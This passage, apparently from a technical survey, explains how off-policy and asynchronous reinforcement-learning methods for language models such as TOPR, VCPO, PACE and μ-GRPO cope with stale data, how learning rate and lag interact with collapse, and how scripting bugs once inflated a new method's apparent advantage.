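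Cao and colleagues give a further reason for lowering the baseline when the loss includes a KL penalty. With the lower baseline, the trained policy does nearly as well as any single policy the old data covers, given enough data. Their guarantee would otherwise require the old data to cover every policy the model could become. The required shift in the baseline is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

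In a less encouraging outside test, Lei and colleagues compared Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO at a lag of 32 to 47 updates. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. It did worse than GRPO on AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 but better on the other four. CISPO and MinPRO, which use importance weights, reached 56.8% and 59.4% in the same setting. Lei and colleagues report only one setting for how far they lowered the baseline, so tuning might narrow the gap.

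Leaving out μ's probabilities can unbalance successes and failures in another way. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that successes and failures can enter the loss at different scales even when their advantages sum to zero, because each advantage multiplies a log-probability and some answers are much less likely than others.

### Letting old failures fade

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) treats successes and failures differently without lowering the baseline. It gives every success a weight of 1 but keeps the sequence-level importance weight for failures, capped at 1, so it drops importance weighting only for successes.

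Le Roux and colleagues designed TOPR to fix a flaw in the unweighted policy gradient. Old failures stay in the data even after the model has become unlikely to produce them, and lowering their log-probability always improves the objective. Because log-probability has no lower limit, training can damage the model by pushing a few answers towards zero probability. TOPR gives a weight of 0.001 to a failure that is now a thousand times less likely than when it was sampled, so that failure has almost no influence.

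| Method | Old success | Old failure |
|---|---|---|
| OAPL | Raises it until it reaches its target | Lowers it until it reaches its target |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | Full weight, larger advantage | Full weight, smaller penalty |
| TOPR | Full weight | Weight falls with its probability |

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each run made one pass over answers from the original model. On grade-school mathematics problems, the unweighted policy gradient improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were invalid. PPO stopped improving because most answers left its clipping interval. TOPR kept improving and did clearly better than training on correct answers alone. On MATH, it nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

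The evidence for the cap on $w$ is weaker, because the exact sequence weight performed as well as TOPR under the default settings. It did worse only when Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and effectively switched off the limit on gradient size.

TOPR worked best when successes supplied only 10 to 20% of the total weight, which seems to contradict the advice to emphasize successes. With rewards of 1 and −1 and half the answers correct, a 20% share requires a baseline of 0.6, well above the mean reward of 0. That baseline would make Asymmetric REINFORCE collapse. TOPR can remain stable with it because failures lose their weight as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

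These answers had at most 512 tokens, and the weight on failures may shrink too fast for longer ones. If log-ratios vary independently by 0.05 per token, as assumed earlier, the median sequence weight is about 0.5 at 512 tokens but 0.007 at 4,000. Most long failures would then have almost no influence, even if π had not learned to avoid them, and TOPR would come close to only imitating successes.

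### How far one synchronization can take the model

Tying the target to μ limits how much the model can improve without new data. When rewards are 1 or 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, as with GRPO's reference penalty, but here each synchronization provides a new starting point. At β = 1, a success rate of 25% can rise to 48% after one round, 71% after two and 87% after three. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs seven rounds to reach a success rate of about 50%. Once π is close to the target, more updates on the same data bring little further improvement.

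A lower β raises this limit, but the stored answers then limit what the model can learn. If μ solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. OAPL's baseline for such a group is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the loss keeps π near μ on those answers. Ritter and colleagues removed these prompts from the first stage of their code experiment. This avoids pulling the model towards failed answers, but the model also learns nothing directly from its hardest problems.

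## Setting lag and learning rate together

Ritter and colleagues trained OAPL stably with 100 updates between synchronizations, while GRPO collapsed in another group's runs at a lag of eight. The loss functions differ, but the two numbers would be hard to compare anyway, because lag counts updates regardless of their size. If the trainer has made $k$ updates since the sampler last received new weights, the parameters have moved by

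$$\eta\,(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_k)$$

where η is the learning rate and each $u$ is the optimizer's step before scaling. Most trainers use Adam or a variant, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the learning rate largely determines the length of a step. Ten updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ move the model as far as 100 updates at 10⁻⁷ if all the steps point the same way. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the 100 small steps take the model only about a third as far as the ten large ones.

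### A sweep over both settings

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate together with the *synchronization interval* $S$, the number of updates between copies of the weights to the sampler. The lag rises from 0 to $S-1$ and then returns to 0, so it averages $(S-1)/2$. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using ordinary GRPO and one update per batch of 2,048 rollouts. The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

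| Interval | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in which $S\eta$ was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ remained stable, and every run in which it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Further runs of the larger model at an interval of 32 were stable at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, which narrows the boundary for that model and interval to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Repeating that model's collapsing runs at this interval with two other random seeds gave the same collapse times.

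Song and colleagues conclude that the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval. The sweep is consistent with this rule but doesn't establish it. On the larger model, the rule predicts that the largest stable rate at an interval of 8 is four times the rate at 32, but the sweep only narrows it to between two and six times.

If a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is stable at an interval of 8, the rule gives about 10⁻⁶ at an interval of 32. Scaling by the average lag, which rises from 3.5 to 15.5, gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ instead. These rates are only illustrative, and training would have collapsed at both combinations in the Llama sweeps.

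### A lower rate can postpone collapse without preventing it

The table also shows that in every run that collapsed, the learning rate times the number of updates before collapse was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the interval. For Qwen3-8B, which Song and colleagues tested only at an interval of 16, this product was twice as large. The model collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates and was still stable after about 800 updates at 10⁻⁷.

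The agreement is exact partly because of how they dated the collapses. They recorded the first copy of the weights that produced bad answers, so each time is known only to within one interval. At an interval of 32 updates and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the first new copy was already bad, so the model could have failed at any point in those updates.

Even so, the pattern means that a lower rate may only have delayed a collapse it seems to have prevented. Suppose a run collapses after 300 updates at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Its budget is 6 × 10⁻⁴, so at 10⁻⁶ it may collapse after 600. A healthy reward at update 500 is then no evidence that the lower rate solved the problem, especially as unstable runs often improve before they fail. The run would have to continue well past update 600 to show that. The 3-billion-parameter model passed a test of this kind at an interval of 32 and a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, training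 for about 1,400 updates when the budget would have run out after 400.

A warning signal would reduce the need for such long tests. *GAC* (2026) tracks the cosine between consecutive gradients, which stays near zero in synchronized training and rises before collapse in asynchronous training. When the cosine is too high, the method shrinks the part of the new gradient that points along the previous one. Song and colleagues found that this signal comes late near the stability boundary. In the run that collapsed after 320 updates, the cosine first fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

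The numerical thresholds don't carry over to other systems. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) reports GRPO runs of about 1,000 updates on Qwen3-1.7B with a staleness of 4 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. At that learning rate, the Llama budget would last six updates. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports higher values for both, with an average of 19 off-policy updates per behaviour policy at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The next run used mini-batches twice as large, and therefore fewer off-policy updates, to make training more stable.

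### How a small bias could grow

Song and colleagues explain the first regularity with a bound on the bias that old data adds to the gradient. Suppose each step $u$ has at most size $U$. After $k$ updates without synchronization, the model is at most $Uk\eta$ away from the sampler. If the gradient changes smoothly, the bias is at most some constant $C$ times that distance:

$$\|\text{bias}\|\le C\,U\,k\,\eta$$

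The constant accounts for the old answers following a different distribution and for the loss using ratios and advantages computed from the old policy. With a synchronization interval of 4, the bound cycles through values proportional to 0, 1, 2 and 3, returning to zero at each synchronization. Its average is proportional to the mean lag times the learning rate.

The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, which determines whether errors accumulate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make updates too large or too small. Suppose the success rate on a hard prompt has risen from 10% to 30% since the last synchronization. The old rewards have a standard deviation of 0.30 and fresh ones would have 0.46, so the update is about 1.5 times too large and pushes the model further in the direction it has just moved. On an easy prompt where success rose from 70% to 90%, the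 update is about a third too small. This calculation assumes very large groups, and the effect disappears in groups of two or three.

The second part of the explanation is a feedback model. Let $s$, between 0 and 1, measure how consistently the updates point in one direction during a synchronization cycle. The next cycle's value is

$$s_{\text{next}}=\Phi(\gamma s),\qquad \gamma=\text{constant}\times\text{mean lag}\times\eta$$

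where Φ is a curve that levels off at 1, because Adam limits the size of each step. One curve that Song and colleagues give as an example is $\Phi(r)=r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With γ at 0.5, a consistency of 0.4 falls to 0.20 and then 0.10, and the drift dies out. With γ at 2, a consistency of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59 and settles at 0.87.

A fixed value of mean lag times learning rate separates the two outcomes. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it lies between 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.55 × 10⁻⁶. Above this value, the model drifts at a nearly constant speed and leaves the region where the old data is still useful once the learning rates summed over its steps reach a fixed total. Below it, the steps mostly cancel, so a stable run can continue far past that total.

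Song and colleagues did not measure the drift or the direction of the bias, so the feedback remains a hypothesis. The example curve also fits the collapse times poorly. It implies that the run with an interval of 32 and a rate of 10⁻⁷, just above the boundary, should drift more slowly than the run with an interval of 8 and a rate of 10⁻⁶ and need at least 1.5 times the budget. According to the recorded times, the ratio is at most 1.33. A curve that jumps straight to fast drift at the boundary would fit better.

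### Letting the effective sample size set the rate

A fixed learning rate has to suit the worst batches of a run. Huang and colleagues instead adjust the rate for each batch in a method called Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO). In their run at a lag of up to ten updates, the effective sample size (ESS) fell before training collapsed, so VCPO treats the ESS as the real batch size. With Adam, engineers commonly scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which gives

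$$\eta_{\text{batch}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share of this batch}}{\text{ESS share on-policy}}}$$

where the ESS share is the ESS divided by the number of answers. If the share is 0.2 and an on-policy batch has 0.8, the learning rate halves. A tenfold cut would require the share to fall to 1% of its on-policy value. VCPO truncates the weights in the gradient at 8 but computes the ESS from the untruncated ones, since truncation would hide the problem.

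The second part of VCPO is a baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient. For answers with sequence weights $w_i$, rewards $R_i$ and gradients of their log-probability $g_i$, it is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2}$$

Suppose one correct answer has a weight of 3, three wrong ones have weights of 0.5 each, and all the gradients are equally large. The ordinary baseline is 0.25, so the correct answer's gradient is multiplied by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and each wrong one's by −0.125. The new baseline is 0.92, which changes these factors to 0.23 and −0.46, so the correct answer no longer dominates the update.

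Computing this baseline normally takes two backward passes. Huang and colleagues need only one, because they accumulate the gradients with and without the rewards in separate buffers and combine them at the end. Each step takes 19% longer and uses 14% more memory. A fixed baseline would leave the expected gradient unchanged if the weights were exact, but here they are truncated, so the baseline also shifts what the model learns.

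VCPO avoided collapse in the tests at lags of 10 and 12. The table compares it with synchronous training of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, lag 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500, lag 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, lag 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The last row corresponds to about 105 hours on four GPUs for synchronous training and 42 for VCPO. VCPO was 2.5 times faster because each step took a little over half as long and it needed 220 steps instead of 300. The reduction in steps is less certain, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and accuracy on it is noisy.

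VCPO also remained stable and matched synchronous accuracy at a lag of 128, although raising the lag above 10 did not make training any faster. Lowering the learning rate alone, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended at a lower accuracy. All of these tests used dense models, so they don't show how well VCPO works with mixture-of-experts models.

VCPO and the feedback model rest on conflicting views of noise. Huang and colleagues blame noisy gradients for collapse, which suggests that larger batches should help. In the feedback model, noise breaks up the drift, so larger batches would lower the highest stable learning rate. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) supports the first view. It compares 74 runs and attributes stability to small steps averaged over many rollouts. In representative runs, training failed within 200 steps with several updates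 per batch but not with one. However, the runs also differed in starting model, answer length, clipping and reward. Until someone varies batch size alone, an engineer who changes it should look for the stability boundary again.

### Lowering the rate when answers grow longer

Learning rate also affects the training-inference mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch, so π and μ differed only because of software. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the mismatch grew and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. With the same software and a rate of 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed much smaller. They suggest that large updates move the model into regions where rounding errors have more effect, but leave the question open.

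They argue for a lower rate because, for small steps, progress is proportional to the learning rate while the damage from gradient noise is proportional to its square. A low rate from the start would waste the early, stable part of training, so they keep the initial rate for one *decay period* and then halve it after every further period, down to a tenth of the initial value.

They time the decay by answer length, because longer answers accumulate more mismatch, and they treat a sudden surge in length as an early warning. In both models they tested, the average answer jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, at around step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

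| Model | Length surge | Decay periods that kept training stable | Period that was too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 and 204 | 250 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 100 and 160 | 204 |

They recommend a decay period of 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs. The evidence for that factor comes from only two models, and a period of 2.3 times the surge step already failed on both. The shortest periods did only slightly worse than the best ones, so starting the decay soon after the surge is safer.

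The schedule also prevented the collapse otherwise seen with masked token weights, and it improved accuracy when added to truncated weights. Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in this setup, although Qi, Liu and colleagues had found it sufficient in theirs. The schedule stabilized the FP16 run too. The Llama sweeps are a reason for caution, though, because a run that fails after 300 updates at 10⁻⁶ might last 3,000 at 10⁻⁷ even if the lower rate only delays the failure.

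### Where lag builds up

The synchronization interval is only one source of lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model is writing an answer from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Suppose version 7 of the model writes the first 3,000 tokens of an answer and version 9 writes the last 1,000. The trainer is at version 9 when the answer is finished and at version 13 when it uses the answer. The average generation lag is (3,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 0)/4,000 = 1.5 updates, and the waiting lag is 13 − 9 = 4 updates, for a total of 5.5.

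Waiting lag grows when the sampler produces answers faster than the trainer uses them. By Little's law, the average wait equals the queue's length divided by the rate at which items leave it. If 96 groups are waiting and the trainer takes 12 per update, each group waits eight updates on average. A long queue doesn't make a busy trainer any faster, so most of this lag brings no benefit. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system whose queue stayed almost empty. The system's total lag was about 3.3 updates, nearly all from other parts of the pipeline.

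PACE, a method from Li, Ling and colleagues, discards finished answers when the queue exceeds a target length. If the target is 24 groups of answers and 96 are waiting, it aims to reject 75%, starting with the stalest. It fully counts the lag that builds up while an answer waits in the queue, but discounts the lag that builds up during generation if the newer model still gives the beginning of the answer similar probabilities.

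The discount matters because hard problems tend to need long answers, which take longer to write and accumulate more lag. In *DORA* (2026), answers with a lag of one were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for those with no lag, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. The answers with a lag of one were also 47% longer. A rule that rejects answers by age alone therefore removes hard problems from training. Equal success rates don't show that training on older answers is harmless, because they measure the model that wrote the answers.

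With Qwen3-8B, PACE averaged 41.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for asynchronous training without filtering and 41.1% for synchronous training. Rejecting by age alone gave 39.2%, and ignoring waiting lag gave 36.2%. These scores come from the best checkpoints, chosen on the same benchmarks. In a timing test on six GPUs, a training step took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 without filtering and 97 with synchronous training. But PACE discards answers that the system has already generated. A team can shorten the queue with less waste by moving processors from the sampler to the trainer.

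A longer lag also requires a lower learning rate. If progress per update is proportional to the rate, extending the interval from 8 to 32 helps only if each update becomes four times faster. In this timing test, removing synchronization made steps 3.7 times faster, and Huang and colleagues found no further speedup beyond a lag of 10. The best lag is therefore usually the smallest one that keeps the processors busy.

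### A calibration procedure

1. Use the version number stored with each token to log generation lag and waiting lag separately. Log the spread as well as the average, since a single batch can mix several delays, as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out.
2. Shorten the queue until the trainer occasionally has to wait, then lengthen it slightly. Choose the shortest synchronization interval that doesn't slow the system down.
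3. Keep the model, batch size, answer limit, loss and number format fixed. Try learning rates a factor of two apart until at least one run collapses and one doesn't. If no rate that learns at a useful speed collapses within the planned length of training, the lag is not a problem.
4. For each run that collapsed, multiply the learning rate by the number of updates before the collapse. If the products are similar, use their average as the budget.
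5. Divide the budget by the rate of the surviving run, and continue that run for at least twice as many updates. With a budget of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, collapse would be due after 1,200 updates, so the test should last 2,400. If the planned training is longer, test for its full length.
6. To try another interval, change the learning rate in inverse proportion to the measured average lag and repeat the long test. For a replay buffer, use the average age of the rollouts in each batch. This is only a first guess, because the Llama sweeps used each rollout once.
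7. Compare the stable combinations by the time they take to reach the same accuracy on held-out problems. Start the full run at about half the highest stable rate, lower the rate when the ESS falls, and calibrate again if answers become much longer.

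## Finding out why a run with old data failed

A lower learning rate can keep a run from collapsing without revealing what was wrong with it. The algorithm may handle old answers badly, or the setup may be using different data or a different loss than the engineer intended. The reward curve can look the same in both cases. Tian and colleagues traced a collapse to the algorithm, specifically to certain tokens in wrong answers. Pan (2026) found in *Probe the Harness* that errors in scripts and code had made a new method look better than the standard ones.

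### 1,024 updates between generation stages

Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, divides a run of 4,096 updates into four stages. Here μ is the number of updates per stage, and the paper writes β for the behaviour policy. At the start of each stage, the model generates eight answers to each of 32,768 prompts, and the inference engine logs every token's probability. The trainer then makes 1,024 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, each on a different set of 32 prompts. The lag therefore rises from 0 to 1,023 within each stage, but the trainer uses each rollout only once.

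Plain GRPO works poorly on this schedule with either a tight or a loose clipping interval. With the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens lose their gradient as π moves away from μ, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B levels off too low. With an interval of 0 to 5, clipping affects few tokens and the model learns quickly, but it collapses partway through the run.

The lower limit of 0 has no effect, because a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of a wrong answer's tokens, however unlikely they already are. The average ratio of tokens with negative advantage dropped sharply in the runs that collapsed and stayed close to 1 in the stable runs.

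### Removing tokens to locate the damage

Tian and colleagues kept the loose interval and removed different tokens from answers with negative advantage to find out which updates caused the damage. They call a token a *trigger* if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.0001.

| Removed from the update | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| All triggers | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
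| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer, if it contains a trigger | Stable |

The third row is the most informative, because training was stable even though every trigger stayed in the update.

GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio, so a trigger, whose ratio is tiny, has little direct effect. The tokens after it can have ordinary ratios and keep nearly their full gradient, although the current policy would almost never reach them. Suppose the four tokens of a wrong answer have ratios of 1.0, 0.0001, 0.9 and 1.1. GRPO weights the last two by 0.9 and 1.1. Their prefix weights, which are the products of all the ratios up to and including each token, are 0.00009 and 0.000099, so GRPO weights both tokens at least 10,000 times too heavily.

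Tian and colleagues prove that this mismatch in prefix probabilities can be very large even when a token's own ratio looks normal. Suppose a share $m$ of the old token positions come after a trigger, and π reaches them only $r$ times as often as μ did. The Pearson χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, is then at least $m(1-r)^2/r$. When $m$ is 1% and $r$ is 0.0001, this lower bound is about 100.

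The same positions add at most 0.01 to the divergence in the opposite direction. The usual χ² metric averages squared ratios over old tokens, so it responds mainly to ratios that have grown. An engineer who logs only that metric could miss the problem.

The proof doesn't show that the mismatch causes collapse. In the paper's example, the token after the trigger has a probability of 1 under both policies, so its gradient is zero and it can do no harm. The evidence for harm comes from the masking experiment, which didn't control for the number of tokens removed. In the first stage of later runs, masking the non-trigger tokens after the first trigger removed 11.7% of all tokens, and masking the later triggers as well removed 13.4%. Triggers therefore seem to be a small minority, and the masks that worked removed far more negative updates than the one that failed. Removing equally many tokens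 from wrong answers without triggers would show whether the tokens' position matters or only their number.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, which kept training stable by blocking single tokens. That method blocks a token's update as soon as the token's probability has fallen too far, so few tokens should ever reach a ratio of 0.0001, whereas the trigger mask acts only after a token has reached that ratio.

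### Dropping the whole answer

μ-GRPO keeps the interval of 0 to 5 and drops any answer with negative advantage that contains a trigger. Tian and colleagues call this the *negative-advantage veto*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it removed 15.2% of tokens in the first stage and less than 0.4% in each later one. Averaged over the stages, it removed between 0.2% and 4.0% of tokens on the five models they tested.

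The scope of the veto made little difference. Dropping whole answers gave an average accuracy of 48.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, and the two narrower masks gave 47.6% and 47.9%. The threshold mattered more. Accuracy fell from 47.6% with a threshold of one in a million to 46.4% at 0.01 and 45.2% at 0.1, probably because higher thresholds discard answers that are still useful.

The upper clipping limit is still needed when the veto is on. Accuracy stayed above 47% when that limit was 3 or 10 instead of 5, but fell to 43.6% with no upper limit. At an ordinary four updates per batch, the veto never triggered, so leaving it on does no harm when the data is fresh.

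### The 2.2-fold and 1.53-fold speedups

The table compares μ-GRPO with GRPO at the standard four updates per batch and at 1,024. Accuracy is the average over the five benchmarks. The speedup compares how long μ-GRPO and standard GRPO took to run 4,096 updates on the same four GPUs.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 1.22 |
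| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 2.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 1.21 |

The average speedup is 1.53. The paper's headline figure of 2.2 is instead R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's speedup in reaching standard GRPO's accuracy. Over the full 4,096 updates, that model trained only 1.21 times as fast, taking 51.3 hours instead of 61.9.

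The average speedup also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B, where μ-GRPO gained the most speed but lost 2.1 points of accuracy. On the four models where μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO's accuracy, the average speedup is about 1.35x, which saves roughly a quarter of the time.

μ-GRPO saves time by switching between generation and training four times instead of 1,024, and by letting the inference engine use memory that training would otherwise occupy. Every run generated the same number of answers, so the results show that GRPO can tolerate old answers, but they don't show that it can tolerate repeated use of the same ones.

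M2PO, the adaptive token mask, was also stable with 1,024 updates per stage. It scored at most 1.4 points below standard GRPO on any of the five models and beat μ-GRPO by 1.9 points on Qwen3-8B, but it took longer than μ-GRPO on all five. A run can therefore stay stable on very old data without a rule that targets the tokens after a trigger.

The speedup was larger on programming problems, where training took 45.7 hours instead of 98.9 and accuracy was 38.6% instead of 39.3%. In an asynchronous test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, allowing a lag of up to 1,024 updates cut training from 22.3 hours to 17.4, and accuracy was 47.7% instead of 47.9%. The sampler still received new weights every four updates, so the typical lag may have been far below the maximum.

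Fresh answers still helped even with the veto. With 4,096 updates in total, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0% with four stages, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. Each score comes from the best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so a decline late in training would not show.

### A new method that seemed to win everywhere

Pan was testing *self-anchored normalization* (SAN), which trains on old answers without using μ's probabilities. It gives less weight to tokens that the current policy finds surprising. Let $\ell_t=-\log\pi(y_t)$ be a token's surprisal and $\bar\ell$ the average over the answer. SAN minimizes

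$$A\,\frac{\sum_t c_t\ell_t}{\mathrm{sg}\big(\sum_t c_t\ell_t\big)},\qquad c_t=\min\Big(1,\frac{\bar\ell}{\ell_t}\Big)$$

where sg means that the trainer treats the denominator as a constant, as it also does with $c_t$. For surprisals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 3.4, the average is 1. The first three tokens keep a weight of 1, and the last gets 0.29.

Pan compared SAN with clipping and with token weights truncated at 2, in two systems. In verl, an open-source training library, Pan sent the sampler new weights only every 64 or 96 updates. In a small single-GPU trainer, a queue delayed each batch by 32 updates. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 100 updates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

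SAN or one of its variants performed best in both systems. With new weights every 96 updates, the clipped baseline peaked at 73 to 74% accuracy and then fell below 30% for all three data orders, while the variant SAN⁺ ended at 75 to 77%. Pan then read the launch scripts and logs line by line and found four errors.

### A clip fraction of exactly zero

In verl, Pan computed the clipped ratio using probabilities recomputed by the trainer instead of those recorded by the sampler, and made only one update per batch. Every ratio was therefore 1 and clipping had no effect, so the baseline was GRPO with no correction for old data.

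A run can log no clipped tokens even when training is not well-behaved. In all 21 baseline runs with a delayed sampler, the logged share of clipped tokens was exactly zero at every update. Yet in the runs where the sampler received new weights every 96 updates, the KL between sampler and trainer reached 7 to 9 nats per token. At 7 nats, the geometric mean of the token ratios is about 1/1,100, so a working clip would have acted on many tokens.

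*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) lists this use of recomputed probabilities as a common mistake in training language models. When Pan instead used truncated weights computed from the sampler's recorded probabilities, accuracy ended at 76 to 79%. Pan didn't rerun the clipped baseline with the right denominator, so the experiment doesn't show how well clipping handles this lag.

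### A seed that never reached one method

The launch script stored extra options, including the seed for the data order, in a variable. When truncated weighting was on, a later line overwrote that variable. The three runs with truncated weights were therefore labeled as different seeds but used the same data order. Their scores still differed slightly because generating answers is random, so the runs looked as if they had used different seeds.

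With the intended seeds and new weights every 64 updates, two of the three scores rose, one from 77.6% to 78.5% and the other from 77.0% to 80.8%. The average lead of SAN and its variants shrank from 2.5 points to 0.9, and truncated weighting won on one of the three data orders. Pan recommends comparing methods separately for each data order, and checking the order by comparing the prompt numbers in each run's first batches.

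### One batch used for 33 updates

The queue in the single-GPU trainer always supplied its oldest batch, and removed that batch only once the queue held 33 batches. Until then the oldest batch was the first one, so the first 33 updates all used the same 48 answers. Pan had logged the age of the data, which rose from 0 to 32 as planned. Counting the distinct batches would have revealed the error, because 100 updates used only 68 of them.

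With truncated weights, the reward fell to zero after update 50, well after the repetition had ended. The effective sample size fell and many token weights approached zero before the gradients grew sharply. These signs usually indicate old data and unstable importance weights, and Pan at first explained the failure that way.

Pan then filled the queue with 33 different batches from the initial model before training began. The age of the data at each update, the learning rate and the batch size stayed the same, but truncated weighting no longer failed. Its average reward over the last ten updates was 0.70 in both new runs, compared with 0.00 in the four earlier ones. **Repeated use of one batch, and not the age of the data alone, had caused the collapse.** SAN was much less sensitive to this repetition, with rewards of 0.73 to 0.86 before the change and 0.83 after it.

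Pan didn't test why repetition does this. Truncated weighting may be one reason, because it multiplies a token's update by its ratio, capped at 2. Each pass that makes a successful token more likely also increases its weight in the next pass, so the model may quickly memorize a small batch.

The collapse occurred in only one configuration. With the same faulty queue, runs with truncated weighting ended with rewards of 0.57 to 0.82 on two 3-billion-parameter models, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model when Pan trained only a small set of added weights. The larger models also had lower learning rates. Training on the same 48 answers 33 times in a row is also much more extreme than drawing each answer twice from a large buffer.

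### Losses that differed from their equations

Pan's draft described SAN⁺ as SAN with a different anchor in place of $\bar\ell$. The anchor for each token is the larger of $\bar\ell$ and the token's surprisal under a fixed reference model. But the code also divided by the sum of these anchors, whereas the equation divided by the sum of the weighted surprisals. Another variant had a similar discrepancy. The accuracy figures were still correct, but they did not isolate the anchor's effect.

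Evaluating the loss on fixed numbers exposes this error, but a short training run doesn't, because the model still trains with the wrong loss. The loss as written always equals $A$, because its numerator and denominator have the same value. For the four surprisals above, and reference surprisals of at most 1, the code's version gives $A\times1.6/4=0.4A$, and its gradient is also 2.5 times too small.

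*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a similar bug in TRL, another widely used training library. With one setting, the correction to the KL penalty used the average ratio over the whole answer instead of each token's own ratio. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the intended calculation, and no automated metric had revealed it.

### The comparison after the repairs

The table gives final accuracy on verl and reward over the last ten updates on the single-GPU trainer.

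| Setting | Baseline before | Baseline after | SAN or its variants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl, new weights every 96 updates | 11%, 28%, 10% (uncorrected GRPO) | 76%, 78%, 79% (truncated weights) | 77%, 75%, 77% (SAN⁺) |
| verl, new weights every 64 updates | 76%, 78%, 77% (truncated weights) | 76%, 79%, 81% (truncated weights) | 78% to 81% |
| Single GPU, lag of 32 | 0.00 in four runs (truncated weights) | 0.70, 0.70 (truncated weights) | 0.83, 0.83 |

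On verl, the methods now score about the same. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points. In a single run at twice the learning rate, truncated weighting scored 83.7%, against 73.3% for SAN⁺.

On the single-GPU trainer, SAN still leads by 7 to 10 points on problems outside the training set. The two systems differ in learning rate, batch size, KL penalty, lag pattern and inference engine, and Pan hasn't tested which difference matters. Part of the benefit of SAN's token weights comes from step size. When Pan gave every update the same gradient size, that benefit shrank from 5.9 points to 2.0 in one run and from 7.4 to 6.3 in the other.

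These results come from one benchmark with short answers, and all the repaired comparisons use the same small model, trained for 100 updates. They are weak evidence about whether SAN or truncated weighting is better in general. The case for Pan's checks is stronger, because each error is visible in the code or the data regardless of which model is trained.

### Matching a symptom to a test

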